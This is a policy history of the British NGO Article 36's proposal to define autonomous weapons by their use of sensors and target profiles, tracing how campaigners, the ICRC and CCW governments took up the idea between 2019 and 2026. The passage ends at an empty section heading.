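# Article 36 and the sensor-based definition of autonomous weapons, 2019–2024

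## Why did Article 36 want a different starting point from "autonomy"?

Diplomats usually define an autonomous weapons system as a weapon that selects and strikes targets without further human action after someone has activated it. Governments have discussed since 2014 whether such weapons need their own treaty, but for much of that time they have disagreed about which weapons the term covers. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons policy, proposed a different scope in 2019. It argued that a treaty should cover every system that, once a person has activated it, uses sensor data to determine where and when it applies force. The treaty would ban some of these systems and regulate the use of the rest.

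### The organisation and the Geneva talks

Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash founded Article 36 in Oslo on 21 January 2011. According to its founding notice, they named it after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. That treaty article, reproduced on the International Committee of the Red Cross casebook page *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Governments carry out these weapons reviews. The organisation lobbies governments, drafts policy and works in coalitions, but has no part in the reviews.

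Moyes worked in landmine clearance before he turned to policy and co-chaired the Cluster Munition Coalition. According to Article 36's staff page, he also coordinated Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, until 2024, and sits on the UK Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel. As a campaigner, he has also criticised the ministry's policy.

The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty framework with 125 parties, and began with informal meetings in Geneva in 2014. In 2016 the parties agreed a mandate for a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, they deliberately kept the mandate broad because they still held very different views of the problem's scope. The group decides by consensus, and it still had no common definition of its subject when SWP, a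 foreign-policy institute in Berlin, reviewed its work (SWP 2022).

Article 36's first contribution to this debate was a standard for the people who use weapons. A British minister had promised Parliament in March 2013 that weapons would always operate under human control. Yet the Ministry of Defence said in its own doctrine that it was "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports possible targets to one that fires based on its own sensor data, and that such an attack could be entirely legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that someone always sets some parameters of a mission, so a promise of human control excludes very little. The organisation instead called for meaningful human control over each attack. An operator would need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and the reasons for treating a particular object as a target. A person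 would have to start the attack by a positive action, and those responsible would have to answer for the outcome.

The same 2013 paper discussed weapons already in service, including ship-mounted anti-missile systems and "sensor-fuzed" munitions, which fire when their sensors detect something that resembles a target. According to the paper, the case for their lawfulness rests on the operator understanding the sensor and controlling where and for how long it works. This reasoning contains much of Article 36's later approach. But at the time Article 36 wanted to ban "fully autonomous" weapons, and governments did not agree on what those were.

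### Rival definitions, 2014–2019

The CCW's own phrase, "lethal autonomous weapons systems" or LAWS, did not help, because no agreed text defined it. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*, a report from the March 2019 session, lists lethality among the most contested elements of a definition, though some delegations insisted it was indispensable. One delegation wanted the definition to include a weapon's ability to move and direct itself.

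States disagreed about what "autonomous" meant. Germany argued in April 2018 that the talks needed a proper distinction between automation and autonomy. On this view, an automatic weapon responds in a fixed and fairly predictable way. An autonomous one, Germany said in March 2019, evaluates a changing situation "without reference to a set of pre-defined goals" and reasons its way to a course of action. France and Germany had by then jointly limited the subject to fully autonomous weapons, "which do not exist to date". Switzerland disagreed, arguing that a weapon could be simple and unintelligent in design and still highly autonomous in its critical functions, the selection and attack of targets. Moyes collected these statements in the notes to *Target profiles*, his August 2019 paper for Article 36.

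The British Ministry of Defence set an even more demanding test, calling a weapon autonomous only if it could understand "higher level intent and direction". In April 2018 the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence found this definition "clearly out of step" with other countries' usage and, as Article 36's *Lords AI committee* reported, gave the government eight months to change it. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told the trade news site Army Technology that the ministry had adopted a non-technical meaning of "autonomous", related to free will. Roboticists use the word for any robot that has sensors and is controlled only by a computer program. The government did not change the definition. It replied, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, that the GGE had yet to reach consensus on one. This reasoning was somewhat circular, since the Lords committee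 had warned that the British definition was itself an obstacle to international agreement.

Suppose a drone circles over an area for hours and dives on any object that matches a stored radar signature. It is not autonomous under the British definition, because it does not understand its commander's intent, or under the German one, because it pursues a goal that people set beforehand. A government that adopts either definition can renounce autonomous weapons and still buy the drone, because it has given up only machines that nobody can yet build.

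Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* made this complaint in April 2016. It described the British concept as permissive towards nearer-term weapons and pointed to Taranis, an experimental BAE Systems stealth drone used to test autonomous target location and engagement. In 2018, Article 36's *Shifting definitions* added that ministers' statements that they had no plans to build or buy autonomous weapons might sound enlightened but still leave Britain free to make its weapons more and more autonomous.

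This does not prove that governments chose their definitions in bad faith. Britain had separately pledged to keep all its weapons under human control, a pledge that would cover the circling drone if ministers had spelled out what control required. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, called for a worldwide prohibition of fully autonomous lethal weapons in a press release from the German Federal Foreign Office (2019). States that already owned missile-defence systems also had an obvious reason to keep them out of any treaty. Moyes recognised that motive and accepted that differences in predictability between weapons matter, but he objected that advocates of a narrow definition were trying to divide a category in two before they had described it.

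### From human control to sensors

For a time Article 36 recommended doing without a definition. In its statement to the GGE on 11 April 2018, *Drawing a line* (2018), its adviser Maya Brehm said that the line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons should rest on human control. Some delegations wanted to reserve the "ultimate decision" for people, and she asked them whether someone makes such a decision by turning on a system without knowing where, when and what it may strike. *Shifting definitions* gave the British government similar advice that July, saying that it would be prudent not to rush to a new definition and more productive to describe the control that people must keep when they choose to apply force in particular places and at particular times.

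That advice did not identify the weapons for which human control is a particular difficulty. A treaty has to do so, because every weapon, even a rifle, calls for human control of some kind. Moyes offered a way to identify them in a short statement to the GGE on 26 March 2019 (Article 36, 2019). He said the discussion concerned systems that compare sensor inputs with a stored characterisation of a target and can apply force to the source of a match. Whoever activates such a system does not know specifically where and when it will strike. He also asked whether some ways of describing a target to a machine were unacceptable, especially when the target was a human being, and whether a commander could understand the description and rely on it not to change during use.

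He made these remarks under the agenda item on human control, and told the chair that they also touched on how to characterise the weapons. The main idea of the reframing is that the same feature both identifies the weapons and makes human control over them hard. That feature is the use of a sensor, rather than a person, to determine where and when a strike happens.

Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars, addressed the same meeting on the same day. In the statement from ICRAC (2019), he too welcomed a move away from definitions of technology and towards control, but he added that states which wanted genuine human control would, by definition, not be using autonomous weapons. For Asaro, the term already implied a loss of control, whereas Moyes's description covers both missile-defence systems, which he thinks commanders can control adequately,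 and weapons he would ban.

*Target profiles* developed the statement into a full argument that August. Moyes called the sequence the "sensor-analysis-force process" and claimed that every conception of autonomous weapons in the Geneva debate referred back to it. A weapon that set its own goals or understood its commander's intent would still have to detect something and act on it. The German definition therefore fits within his scheme. Moyes read it as describing systems that write their own target profiles, the conditions under which they apply force, and suggested that a treaty could prohibit those systems specifically. The treaty could include the ban Germany wanted and still regulate other systems.

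In a podcast that Article 36 recorded in March 2021, he made the slightly weaker claim that the boundary captures "pretty much all" conceptions of an autonomous weapon. He was right to qualify it, because the sensor category leaves out data processing that erodes human deliberation without itself firing anything. His colleague Elizabeth Minor noted in the same recording that some participants also worry about such processing.

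Minor also argued that rules for a list of technologies become obsolete when new ones arrive, whereas a process can stay the same while the hardware changes. A landmine's pressure plate and a radar connected to a trained neural network can both trigger force through the same process. For the same reason, Article 36 has declined to define the subject by artificial intelligence. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, Article 36 (2024) maintained that an autonomous weapons system need not use AI, although AI can make a system harder for its users to understand and predict.

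Moyes's boldest claim in the podcast was that negotiators can write rules without first settling what "autonomous" means. This seems correct as a point about drafting, since an officer can obey a limit on how long a system may search for targets without having a theory of autonomy. It is less convincing as a prediction that the argument over definitions would fade, because a state worried about its existing weapons can dispute a treaty's scope whatever term the treaty uses. Moyes himself had written in 2019 that political anxieties shape how states classify weapons. Minor expected states to agree on a formal definition eventually, in treaty negotiations, and regarded that as a political act.

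Two commentaries Moyes wrote in the following months show what the older vocabulary had led to, including what it had left unclear. In November 2019 the CCW parties adopted eleven Guiding Principles, which Maas hailed as a broad consensus on red lines. Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) was much less enthusiastic. Moyes found the principle on human-machine interaction useful only as a placeholder, since it gave little guidance on what the interaction should be. Another principle used the term "intelligent autonomous technologies" without explaining how these related to LAWS. He also pointed out that the principles, by their own wording, were meant to guide further work and were not themselves policy measures.

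The second commentary, *From "pink eyed terminators" to a clear-eyed response* (Moyes, 2020), examined British statements to the CCW and found, scattered across them, a position close to Article 36's. British officials held that people exert control by limiting a system's target profiles, where and how long it operates, and how many times it may apply force. They also wanted operators to be able to understand how a system works. A government with one of the most futuristic definitions in the debate thus agreed with its critics on much of the substance, which is good evidence that the definition had been hindering discussion. Britain still insisted that existing law was sufficient and that no treaty was needed, a disagreement that better terminology could not resolve.

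### Did Article 36 give up the word "autonomous"?

The later texts keep the established term, "autonomous weapons", although the change can be read as a change of name. Moyes put "autonomy" in quotation marks in 2019 and again in March 2020, and that October the organisation published a paper on "sensor-based weapons systems". Minor spoke of "sensor-based weapons" in the 2021 podcast, which was part of a series on autonomous weapons.

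The clearest case comes from April 2023, when a new House of Lords committee on AI in weapons systems was taking evidence. In *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, Minor recommended that the government use the term "autonomous weapons systems" and defined them as systems that use sensors to determine where and when force will occur, without a person setting this specifically. She advised against the CCW's narrower term, LAWS, because it was specific to one forum. She also thought "lethal" was a poor qualifier, since death is a possible outcome of using any weapon and not a characteristic of some. She was broadly content, with "lethal" removed, with a definition that the United States had proposed with British support. It covered weapons that, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

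Moyes gave the committee the same account in person that June. In the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he applies the sensor definition to "autonomous weapons systems, specifically that form of words" and says that it follows the same basic terms as the Red Cross definition. Article 36 was thus using sensors to explain the old term. This let the organisation present its category as a reading of language that governments already used, whether or not that was the motive. The committee concluded that Britain still lacked an operational definition, and it could see no good reason why. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* quotes the committee's remark that other states and organisations had managed "flexible, technology-agnostic definitions".

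The choice between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) and the broader term also affects what a treaty would cover. In its 2024 submission, Article 36 observed that some states prefer LAWS because they want to keep defensive systems such as Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system, out of the discussion. Article 36 wanted a treaty to regulate the use of those systems but not prohibit them. Article 36's *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons* (2024), published that July, still used the familiar label "autonomous weapons".

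People tend to picture an autonomous weapon as a single object with recognisable features, like a landmine. In its submission to the Secretary-General, Article 36 describes an armed drone that strikes a specific target under a human operator's control. If the same drone instead strikes on instructions from a separate computer and sensor system, it becomes part of an autonomous weapons system. The aircraft itself is unchanged, so an inspector could not tell from the drone alone which way it was being used. Article 36 concluded that the rules should start from what users understand and control in each attack.

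## How does the sensor-based category work, and what rules go with it?

In the sensor-analysis-force process, sensors produce data about the weapon's surroundings, a machine analyses the data, and the weapon applies force at that time and place if the data meet certain conditions. In his August 2019 paper for Article 36, *Target profiles*, Moyes placed all three steps inside an "envelope", the area and period in which they run without human engagement.

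The envelope may be much smaller than the weapon's reach. If a drone flies for six hours but runs the process for only ten minutes over one valley, the commander has to think about that valley and those ten minutes. The steps can also take place in separate machines. A radar, a computer and a launcher kilometres apart form a single system if the radar's data can trigger the launcher with no person in between.

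### "Where and when" versus "what"

Moyes sorted weapons by how a person specifies the target. With most guns, shells and aircraft bombs, a commander judges that the target is in a certain place at a certain time and directs force there, which Moyes called applying force to a "where and when". With other weapons, people specify a type of object in advance, and the weapon applies force when and where its sensors detect a match. He called this applying force to a "what". The distinction drew on remarks that the researcher Heather Roff had made at a CCW meeting in April 2016.

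An ordinary artillery shell belongs to the "where and when" group because a person has decided where and when to apply force, even if the intelligence is wrong, the gun is faulty or a computer does the aiming. Some weapons in this group use a sensor at the moment of detonation. Moyes left them out of his sensor-based category because their trajectory makes the sensor's input inevitable, so the sensor has no real bearing on what they hit.

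A landmine belongs to the "what" group, with a small qualification. The soldier who lays it knows where it will explode, but not when or under whom.

Sensor-fuzed anti-armour munitions combine the two methods. One of them is BONUS, a Swedish-French artillery round. According to BAE Systems' *Bofors 155mm BONUS munition*, the shell releases two smaller munitions, and each searches for its own target in an area of up to 32,000 square metres. Gerhardsson (2002) explained in a symposium presentation, *155 BONUS Sensor Fuzed Munitions*, that each munition scans the ground with infrared detectors from a height of 175 metres, falling at 45 metres a second and spinning 15 times a second. The warhead fires as soon as the detectors register a target, and if they register none, the munition destroys itself. The gun crew therefore chooses a circle about 200 metres across, and sensor data determine what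 is struck within it, and when, over roughly four seconds. BONUS belongs in the category even though the search area is very small and the search very short.

Missile-defence systems also belong in the sensor-based category. Their target profiles may combine a radar signature with a certain speed and direction of travel. The crew switches the system on because it expects missiles, but it doesn't know exactly when or where the system will strike one.

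Guided missiles can fall inside or outside the category Moyes wanted to regulate, depending on whether a person assesses the sensor data. Some home in on an object that an operator has picked out, for example by selecting one radar signal among several. Moyes put these missiles in a separate category because the operator has assessed the sensor data, even though nobody sets the exact time and place of impact.

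The same test excludes software that only proposes targets for a person to approve. Article 36 later considered covering some of this software. Turek, in *Sensor-based targeting systems*, suggested that a treaty could regulate the targeting system as a component in its own right, even when it only proposes targets to an operator.

### What falls within a target profile

A sensor-based weapon can apply force to a target only if someone has turned the idea of that target into a target profile, a set of conditions that sensors can measure. In a typical anti-personnel mine, as Article 36 describes it, the profile is a weight of more than 10 kg. The pressure plate is the sensor, a compressed spring does the analysis, and the explosion is the force. An anti-vehicle mine works in the same way but needs about 150 kg. The figures vary between models, and the podcast episode *Target profiles and labels*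 (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021) gives lower ones of 5 or 10 kg for anti-personnel mines and 30 to 50 kg or more for anti-vehicle mines.

The 150 kg threshold creates a narrower profile than the 10 kg one because fewer things press down that hard. But neither threshold is specific to soldiers or tanks. Farmers, cattle and cars all exceed 10 kg. Buses and tractors exceed 150 kg, and occasionally people do too. Moyes cited 2001 research for Landmine Action, a British non-governmental organisation, which found that a skipping child can easily exert more than 150 kg of downward force and so would set off the mine, even if its designers intended it only for vehicles.

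Article 36 had been making this argument about mines for years. In its 2012 paper *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons*, it called weight a very poor proxy for military status. It thought civilians could be protected only if the trigger did not respond to them, which it considered extremely difficult if not impossible, or if someone kept them away from the weapon. It also complained that nobody had made clear how easily the heat of a civilian vehicle might set off BONUS and similar munitions.

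Gerhardsson reported a trial of 25 BONUS munitions, all with targets in their search areas. Of these, 19 detected a target, 3 gave false alarms and 3 destroyed themselves on reaching the ground, so about one detection in seven was false. His presentation covered tanks, armoured personnel carriers and self-propelled guns but included no results for civilian vehicles, so the published figures do not show how often BONUS would mistake them for targets.

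Designers could make profiles narrower, but a weapon with a very exact profile will miss a tank that stands at an odd angle or in the shade of a tree, as Moyes explained in the podcast. Buyers want some looseness because they do not want a munition that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to fall to the ground without firing.

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet descending to Ali Al Salem air base, partly because the battery used a loose target profile. According to the Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters, were very broad because they covered the many different models available worldwide. The descending Tornado met these criteria. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and should have reflected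 the known threat from Iraq.

Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the findings to Parliament, also listed as causes the failure of the aircraft's identification equipment and weaknesses in the battery's rules of engagement. The battery was following its self-defence rules when it fired, so the case is better evidence about loose profiles than about unsupervised weapons.

Anyone who uses a system in this category is therefore uncertain about what will match the profile and about where and when the system will apply force. Each uncertainty makes the other worse. A crude profile does little harm in an empty desert but is dangerous over a busy road, while a profile tuned to the sound of one particular warship may be safe across a wide stretch of sea. For this reason, Minor (2020), in *'Autonomous' Weapons*, called for two kinds of control, one over the profile and one over the area and time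 in which the system operates.

### Why area, duration and the number of strikes matter

Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that strikes the heat of any vehicle engine. A commander wants to destroy enemy armoured vehicles, but civilian vehicles with hot engines are in the same area. Moyes observed that the chance of hitting a military vehicle may then depend directly on how many civilian ones are present. He gave no figures, so the numbers below are invented for illustration.

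Suppose the area contains 4 military and 6 civilian vehicles, and the weapon is equally likely to strike any of them. A single shot hits a civilian vehicle 60% of the time. If the weapon fires three shots at three different vehicles, the chance that all three are military is 4/10 × 3/9 × 2/8, or 1 in 30. The chance that it hits at least one civilian vehicle is therefore 29 in 30.

The commander can improve these odds without changing the weapon's software. If a smaller search area contains the same 4 military vehicles and only 1 civilian one, a single shot hits the civilian vehicle 20% of the time, and three shots leave it unharmed 40% of the time. Waiting worsens the odds if more civilian vehicles arrive. If 6 more drive into the original area before the weapon fires, the commander's count is out of date and the risk from a single shot rises to 75%.

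Real sensors would not treat every engine alike, so these figures are not estimates for an actual weapon. The commander would still have to know that civilian engines match the profile. Moyes thought it would be "wholly unsatisfactory" for commanders to plead ignorance of this after destroying civilian vehicles. He also held the testers responsible, arguing that it would not be appropriate to test the weapon only on armoured vehicles and then tell commanders that it targets only armoured vehicles.

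In the podcast he called a target profile a "bundle of assumptions about the outside world". Limits on area and duration keep the weapon to places and times where those assumptions are likely to hold. The timing of the decision also matters, because a judgement made days before the search begins may rest on a situation that no longer exists.

Moyes tied these limits to the idea of an attack. International humanitarian law requires people to make legal judgements about each attack, and he argued that the requirement loses its meaning if an attack has no boundaries. A commander could then approve one enormous "attack" and leave a weapon to move from target to target for weeks.

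The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats each occasion on which a system selects and strikes a particular person or object as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the system. Three shots from one activation would be three attacks, and the commander would have to assess every possible strike beforehand. Moyes's proposed rule instead allows several strikes within one attack if the commander sets or controls their number. Under either approach, a commander who cannot foresee the possible strikes should not activate the weapon.

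Limits of this kind already exist for some weapons. A CCW protocol allows certain landmines only in marked, fenced and monitored areas from which civilians are effectively excluded. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons from its ban if they have fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to engage a single target, and meet certain other conditions. Moyes read this as a way to limit how many times a system can apply force in each use. He also wanted commanders to understand the strength of each strike, because a warhead that scatters fragments over a wide area endangers far more bystanders than a single projectile.

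### The November 2019 structure

Article 36 outlined a treaty based on these ideas in a November 2019 policy note by Moyes. The treaty would cover the whole sensor-based category. It would prohibit systems that use sensors to identify people as targets, for reasons Brehm set out in a companion paper, *Targeting people* (2019). It would also prohibit systems too complex for anyone to control meaningfully. Everything else in the category would remain lawful, subject to obligations on how armed forces develop and use it.

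In the accompanying summary, *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems* (2019), Article 36 claimed that states could adopt this structure without first settling what human control is. They would need to agree only on what users must understand and manage. In October 2020 Article 36 produced Stop Killer Robots' leaflet for campaigners, *Regulating Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, which applied the structure to particular weapons. The table adds the artillery shell for comparison.

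| Weapon | What triggers force | Treatment under the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary artillery shell | A person's choice of time and place | Outside the scope |
| Phalanx, a missile-defence gun | A match with an incoming missile | Permitted, with obligations |
| Brimstone, an anti-tank missile, released to search a set area | A match with a vehicle's signature | Permitted, with obligations |
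| Super aEgis II, a sentry gun, in automatic mode | Detection of a person | Prohibited because it targets people |
| Any weapon whose profile changes during use without human approval | Conditions that its user has not approved | Prohibited because nobody can control it meaningfully |

The obligations are deliberately open-ended. Users must limit the area and duration of a system's operation enough to make the legal judgements required of them, and they must understand the system's profile, including what it might strike by mistake. Moyes set no maximum in square metres or minutes because systems and surroundings differ so much that any fixed number would be somewhat arbitrary. As a result, two commanders could interpret the same obligation very differently.

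In August he had also suggested a much firmer rule, a ban on using a system where civilian and military objects are mixed together and both match its profile. This ban would rule out the strike on the ten vehicles. He acknowledged that the risk might arise with weapons some states already use, and in November the idea appeared only as a question for governments.

Minor preferred general principles to technical requirements for similar reasons. A self-destruct mechanism, for example, can help limit how long a weapon operates, but she thought a treaty should first establish the duty to limit that time. Engineers could then find other ways to meet it.

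### Profiles that change and profiles that nobody can explain

The ban on uncontrollable systems follows from a commander's need to know what will trigger a strike. If a commander approves an attack expecting the weapon to strike one type of radar, and the weapon then revises its own profile in flight, the commander's legal judgement no longer applies to the conditions that trigger the strike. Armed forces could still change a profile between uses, as long as they had approved the new one for that system and the commander understood it.

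Moyes anticipated that governments could use national weapons reviews to get round this. A government might approve a weapon's ability to rewrite its profile, then argue that later changes to the profile did not alter the weapon and so needed no new review. He thought this would badly undermine the purpose of the reviews, since what counts as a target is central to any legal assessment of a weapon.

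Machine learning raises a different problem, because a profile can be fixed and still be opaque. In the podcast with Minor and colleagues, Moyes described software that is extremely reliable at identifying tanks. Its users may not know which pattern in the data it responds to, so they cannot tell what else has that pattern. The objects it mistakes for tanks may look nothing like tanks to a person. A high score on pictures of tanks shows that the software rarely misses a tank, but not how often it mistakes other objects for one.

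A developer could reply that enough testing on other objects would reveal the false alarms, even if nobody could explain them. Moyes expected commanders to know only the practical consequences, not every sensor value, but he doubted that any test could reproduce the variety of the real world. His doubt is well founded for a town full of unfamiliar vehicles, but less so for a stretch of open sea where few kinds of object appear.

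The November note reflects some of this caution. It would prohibit machine-learned profiles where commanders do not know which characteristics trigger force and so cannot assess what would cause a false alarm. The 2020 leaflet is broader, giving profiles built through machine learning as an example of a prohibited "black box". Treaty negotiators would have to choose between these versions, because the broader one could ban a weapon whose behaviour its users understand well.

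The ICRC thinks existing law already prohibits weapons whose users cannot understand, predict or explain what they will do, because using them is "tantamount to blind firing" and the law bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. It still recommends an explicit treaty ban. Moyes had argued in 2019 that the law contained no explicit rule on matters such as a system that develops its own profile. He ended both papers with questions for governments that considered existing law sufficient, including whether they would accept a profile that changes after activation without a person certifying the change.

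### Why not program weapons to spare ambulances?

Some participants in the Geneva talks suggested that better software could protect civilians directly. A weapon would strike anything that matched its target profile unless it also detected, say, an ambulance nearby. Moyes distrusted this idea, although it sounds humane.

His legal objection in the Article 36 paper concerns the burden of proof. The law requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person or object is civilian. A list of protected things reverses that presumption because it spares only what sensors can identify as protected, so civilians would have to make themselves recognisable to a machine. The list would also have the same flaws as any other profile. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and markings are harder to see in some conditions. If it became known that a red cross stopped certain weapons from firing,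 that might weaken the emblem's status.

He also feared that commanders would rely on the feature and attack more often, or with less information. In the invented example, if a filter reliably spares 3 of the 6 civilian vehicles, the risk of hitting a civilian vehicle with one shot falls from 60% to 43%. But if the commander trusts the filter enough to allow three shots, the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle rises to 89%.

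This objection depends on a prediction about how commanders behave, for which Moyes offered no direct evidence. If they used the weapon as before, the filter would save lives. He accepted a version of the idea for a ship's missile-defence system that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, provided the crew does not relax its supervision or leave the system running for longer. His proposed rule would allow such features but require commanders to judge the expected harm to civilians as if the features were not there.

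## How far did campaigners and governments adopt the framing?

Stop Killer Robots, the campaign for a treaty, adopted Article 36's sensor-based scope within three months of *Target profiles* and credited Moyes for it. Governments adopted less of the framing. By December 2025 they had provisionally agreed on limits on area, duration and the number of strikes, close to those Article 36 wanted. But the definition they adopted in September 2026 resembles an earlier American one, and its main sentence does not mention sensors.

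### The campaign's debt to Moyes

In Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School proposed a treaty on weapons that "select and engage targets on the basis of sensor inputs". In these weapons, she explained, sensor processing rather than a human determines the object of attack. A footnote cites *Target profiles* for this categorisation. Docherty wanted a broad scope so that problematic technology would not escape regulation.

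Docherty took the treaty's scope from Moyes but developed the rules within it in her own way. Her paper, prepared with her law students in November 2019, keeps the name "fully autonomous weapons" for systems that operate without meaningful human control, and in effect seeks to ban them. Its first obligation is a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, in policing as well as in war. Article 36's structure did not depend on an agreed idea of human control, but Docherty put the concept at the centre and listed its components, including limits on a system's area, duration and types of target. Moyes had proposed similar limits, but she drew her list from international discussions and "numerous publications". Her footnotes therefore show that she took the scope from Moyes, but they don't show that she took the limits from him.

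She also cited Moyes on weapons that target people. She wrote that the treaty "could" prohibit them even if they operated under meaningful human control, because they would kill or injure people on the basis of data such as weight, heat or sound. Within a year, in October 2020, Article 36 produced a leaflet for the campaign that listed such weapons as prohibited. By November the campaign was demanding the ban outright.

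From 2021 the campaign also began to describe weapons that "detect and apply force" to a target based on sensor inputs, where it had earlier used "select and engage". The new wording is closer to Moyes's sensor-analysis-force process. It also suits simple weapons better, since a landmine detects a weight and explodes but can hardly be said to select anyone.

The two organisations also came to have people in common. Moyes was already coordinating the campaign in June 2023. Minor gave evidence for Article 36 in April 2023 and was speaking for the campaign at the GGE by September 2025, when she delivered Stop Killer Robots' *Box I* (2025), a statement on how to define the weapons. The campaign's brief *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) lists her as head of policy. The campaign's later agreement with Article 36 is therefore weak evidence that the framing persuaded outsiders.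 Docherty's paper is better evidence because she worked for other institutions.

### What governments wrote in 2020

In October 2020, Minor looked for elements of Article 36's approach in 30 commentaries and working papers that states had submitted to the CCW that year. At least 14 mentioned limits on the time and area of a system's use, and at least 14 mentioned technical safeguards such as recall or self-destruction. More than ten discussed whether users could predict what a system would do. Switzerland proposed limits on target profiles that would depend on the operating environment. The United States raised the problem of false positives, and France discussed control in the context of individual attacks.

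She found less support for the broad scope. Many states saw the subject much more narrowly, although she argued that every definition in use at the CCW fell within the sensor-based category. Her evidence of support for a broader scope came from that September's GGE meeting, where Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had spoken in favour of considering more systems or avoiding too limited a definition.

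On targeting people, Minor could cite several states that opposed machines making life-and-death decisions, and several that suggested limiting the types of target. The second group had not necessarily discussed which types. A government that wants a weapon to strike only military targets may accept soldiers as targets, so suggestions of this kind do not amount to support for Article 36's ban.

Minor warned in a note that her references to a state did not necessarily mean it supported Article 36's proposals "in whole, in part (or in any way)", or that it shared her view of how to develop its contribution. Britain, for example, favoured many of the same limits but opposed a treaty.

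### The Red Cross definition

The ICRC came much closer to Article 36's wording in its May 2021 position. It defined autonomous weapon systems as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. It explained that, after a person activates or launches such a system, the system triggers a strike in response to sensor information and based on a generalized "target profile". The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

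In 2023, Moyes told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that Article 36's position was in line with this definition. At the same hearing, Noel Sharkey traced the definition to the United States, which he said had begun with a one-line description of a weapon that, once activated, selects and kills targets without further human supervision. He said most states and the ICRC now used some version of that line. The ICRC's text partly supports both men, since its opening sentence resembles the American description and the explanation that follows resembles Moyes's.

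It is harder to tell whether the ICRC borrowed from Moyes. Influence is quite possible, since he had published on target profiles almost two years earlier and both organisations took part in the Geneva talks. But his remark to the Lords was about agreement, and he did not claim to have written or inspired the definition.

The ICRC's recommendations also resembled the structure Article 36 outlined in 2019. The ICRC wanted to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to regulate the others through limits on types of target, duration, geographical scope and scale of use. Much of this list reappeared in the governments' own text.

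### The text the governments negotiated

In 2023 the CCW parties instructed the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. From 2024 the Dutch chair developed these elements in a "rolling text", which he revised between sessions. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), records wording on which the group had provisionally reached consensus.

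Its definition covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The United States, with British support, had earlier proposed a definition with the same three functions. The text had omitted "identify" for a time. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW report vol 14 no 1*, the chair explained in early 2026 that he had restored it.

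| Text | How it describes the weapons | Does it mention sensors? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots, November 2019 | "select and engage targets on the basis of sensor inputs" | Yes |
| ICRC, May 2021 | Select and apply force, triggered by sensor information and a target profile | Yes |
| United States proposal with British support | Identify, select and engage targets once activated | No |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage a target" | No |
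| GGE final report, September 2026 | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | Not in the main sentence |

The difference in wording hardly matters for most modern weapons, because a machine needs some kind of sensor to identify a target. Minor was broadly content with the American definition in 2023, once the word "lethal" was removed. The wording matters more for simple devices such as anti-vehicle mines. Article 36's category plainly includes them, but a government could argue that a pressure plate does not "identify" a vehicle.

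The December text also counts a system as autonomous even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets, which Article 36 had good reason to welcome. The text would therefore cover the circling drone that Germany's old definition left out.

The rules in the text are closer to Article 36's proposals than the definition is. Under the text, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements a system can undertake autonomously. They should also ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Moyes had proposed controls on all of these in 2019. But the text cites no outside source, and its phrasing is closer to the ICRC's list than to his. The ICRC may have carried some of these ideas into the talks, but governments had also been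 proposing time and area limits since at least 2020.

Article 36 wanted some of the rules to be stricter. It sought a ban on weapons that change their own profiles during use, while the December text says only that states "should" ensure this does not happen. The text prohibits autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, and any use whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. This follows the outline of a two-tier approach, but the prohibited tier mostly covers conduct that international humanitarian law already forbids.

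The text contains no explicit ban on targeting people. One clause says that states "should" restrict these weapons to "military objects". Read literally, this would rule out targeting soldiers, but the clause is not worded as a requirement, and its stated purpose is to reduce harm to civilians. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots complained that states had not addressed anti-personnel systems at all. It also feared that the focus on legal compliance would lead states to downplay the wider importance of meaningful human control.

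The campaign and many governments still backed the text as a basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces the governments' support from a joint statement by 42 countries in September 2025. Campaigners evidently cared more about starting negotiations than about getting the word "sensor" into the draft.

### The dispute over paragraph 25

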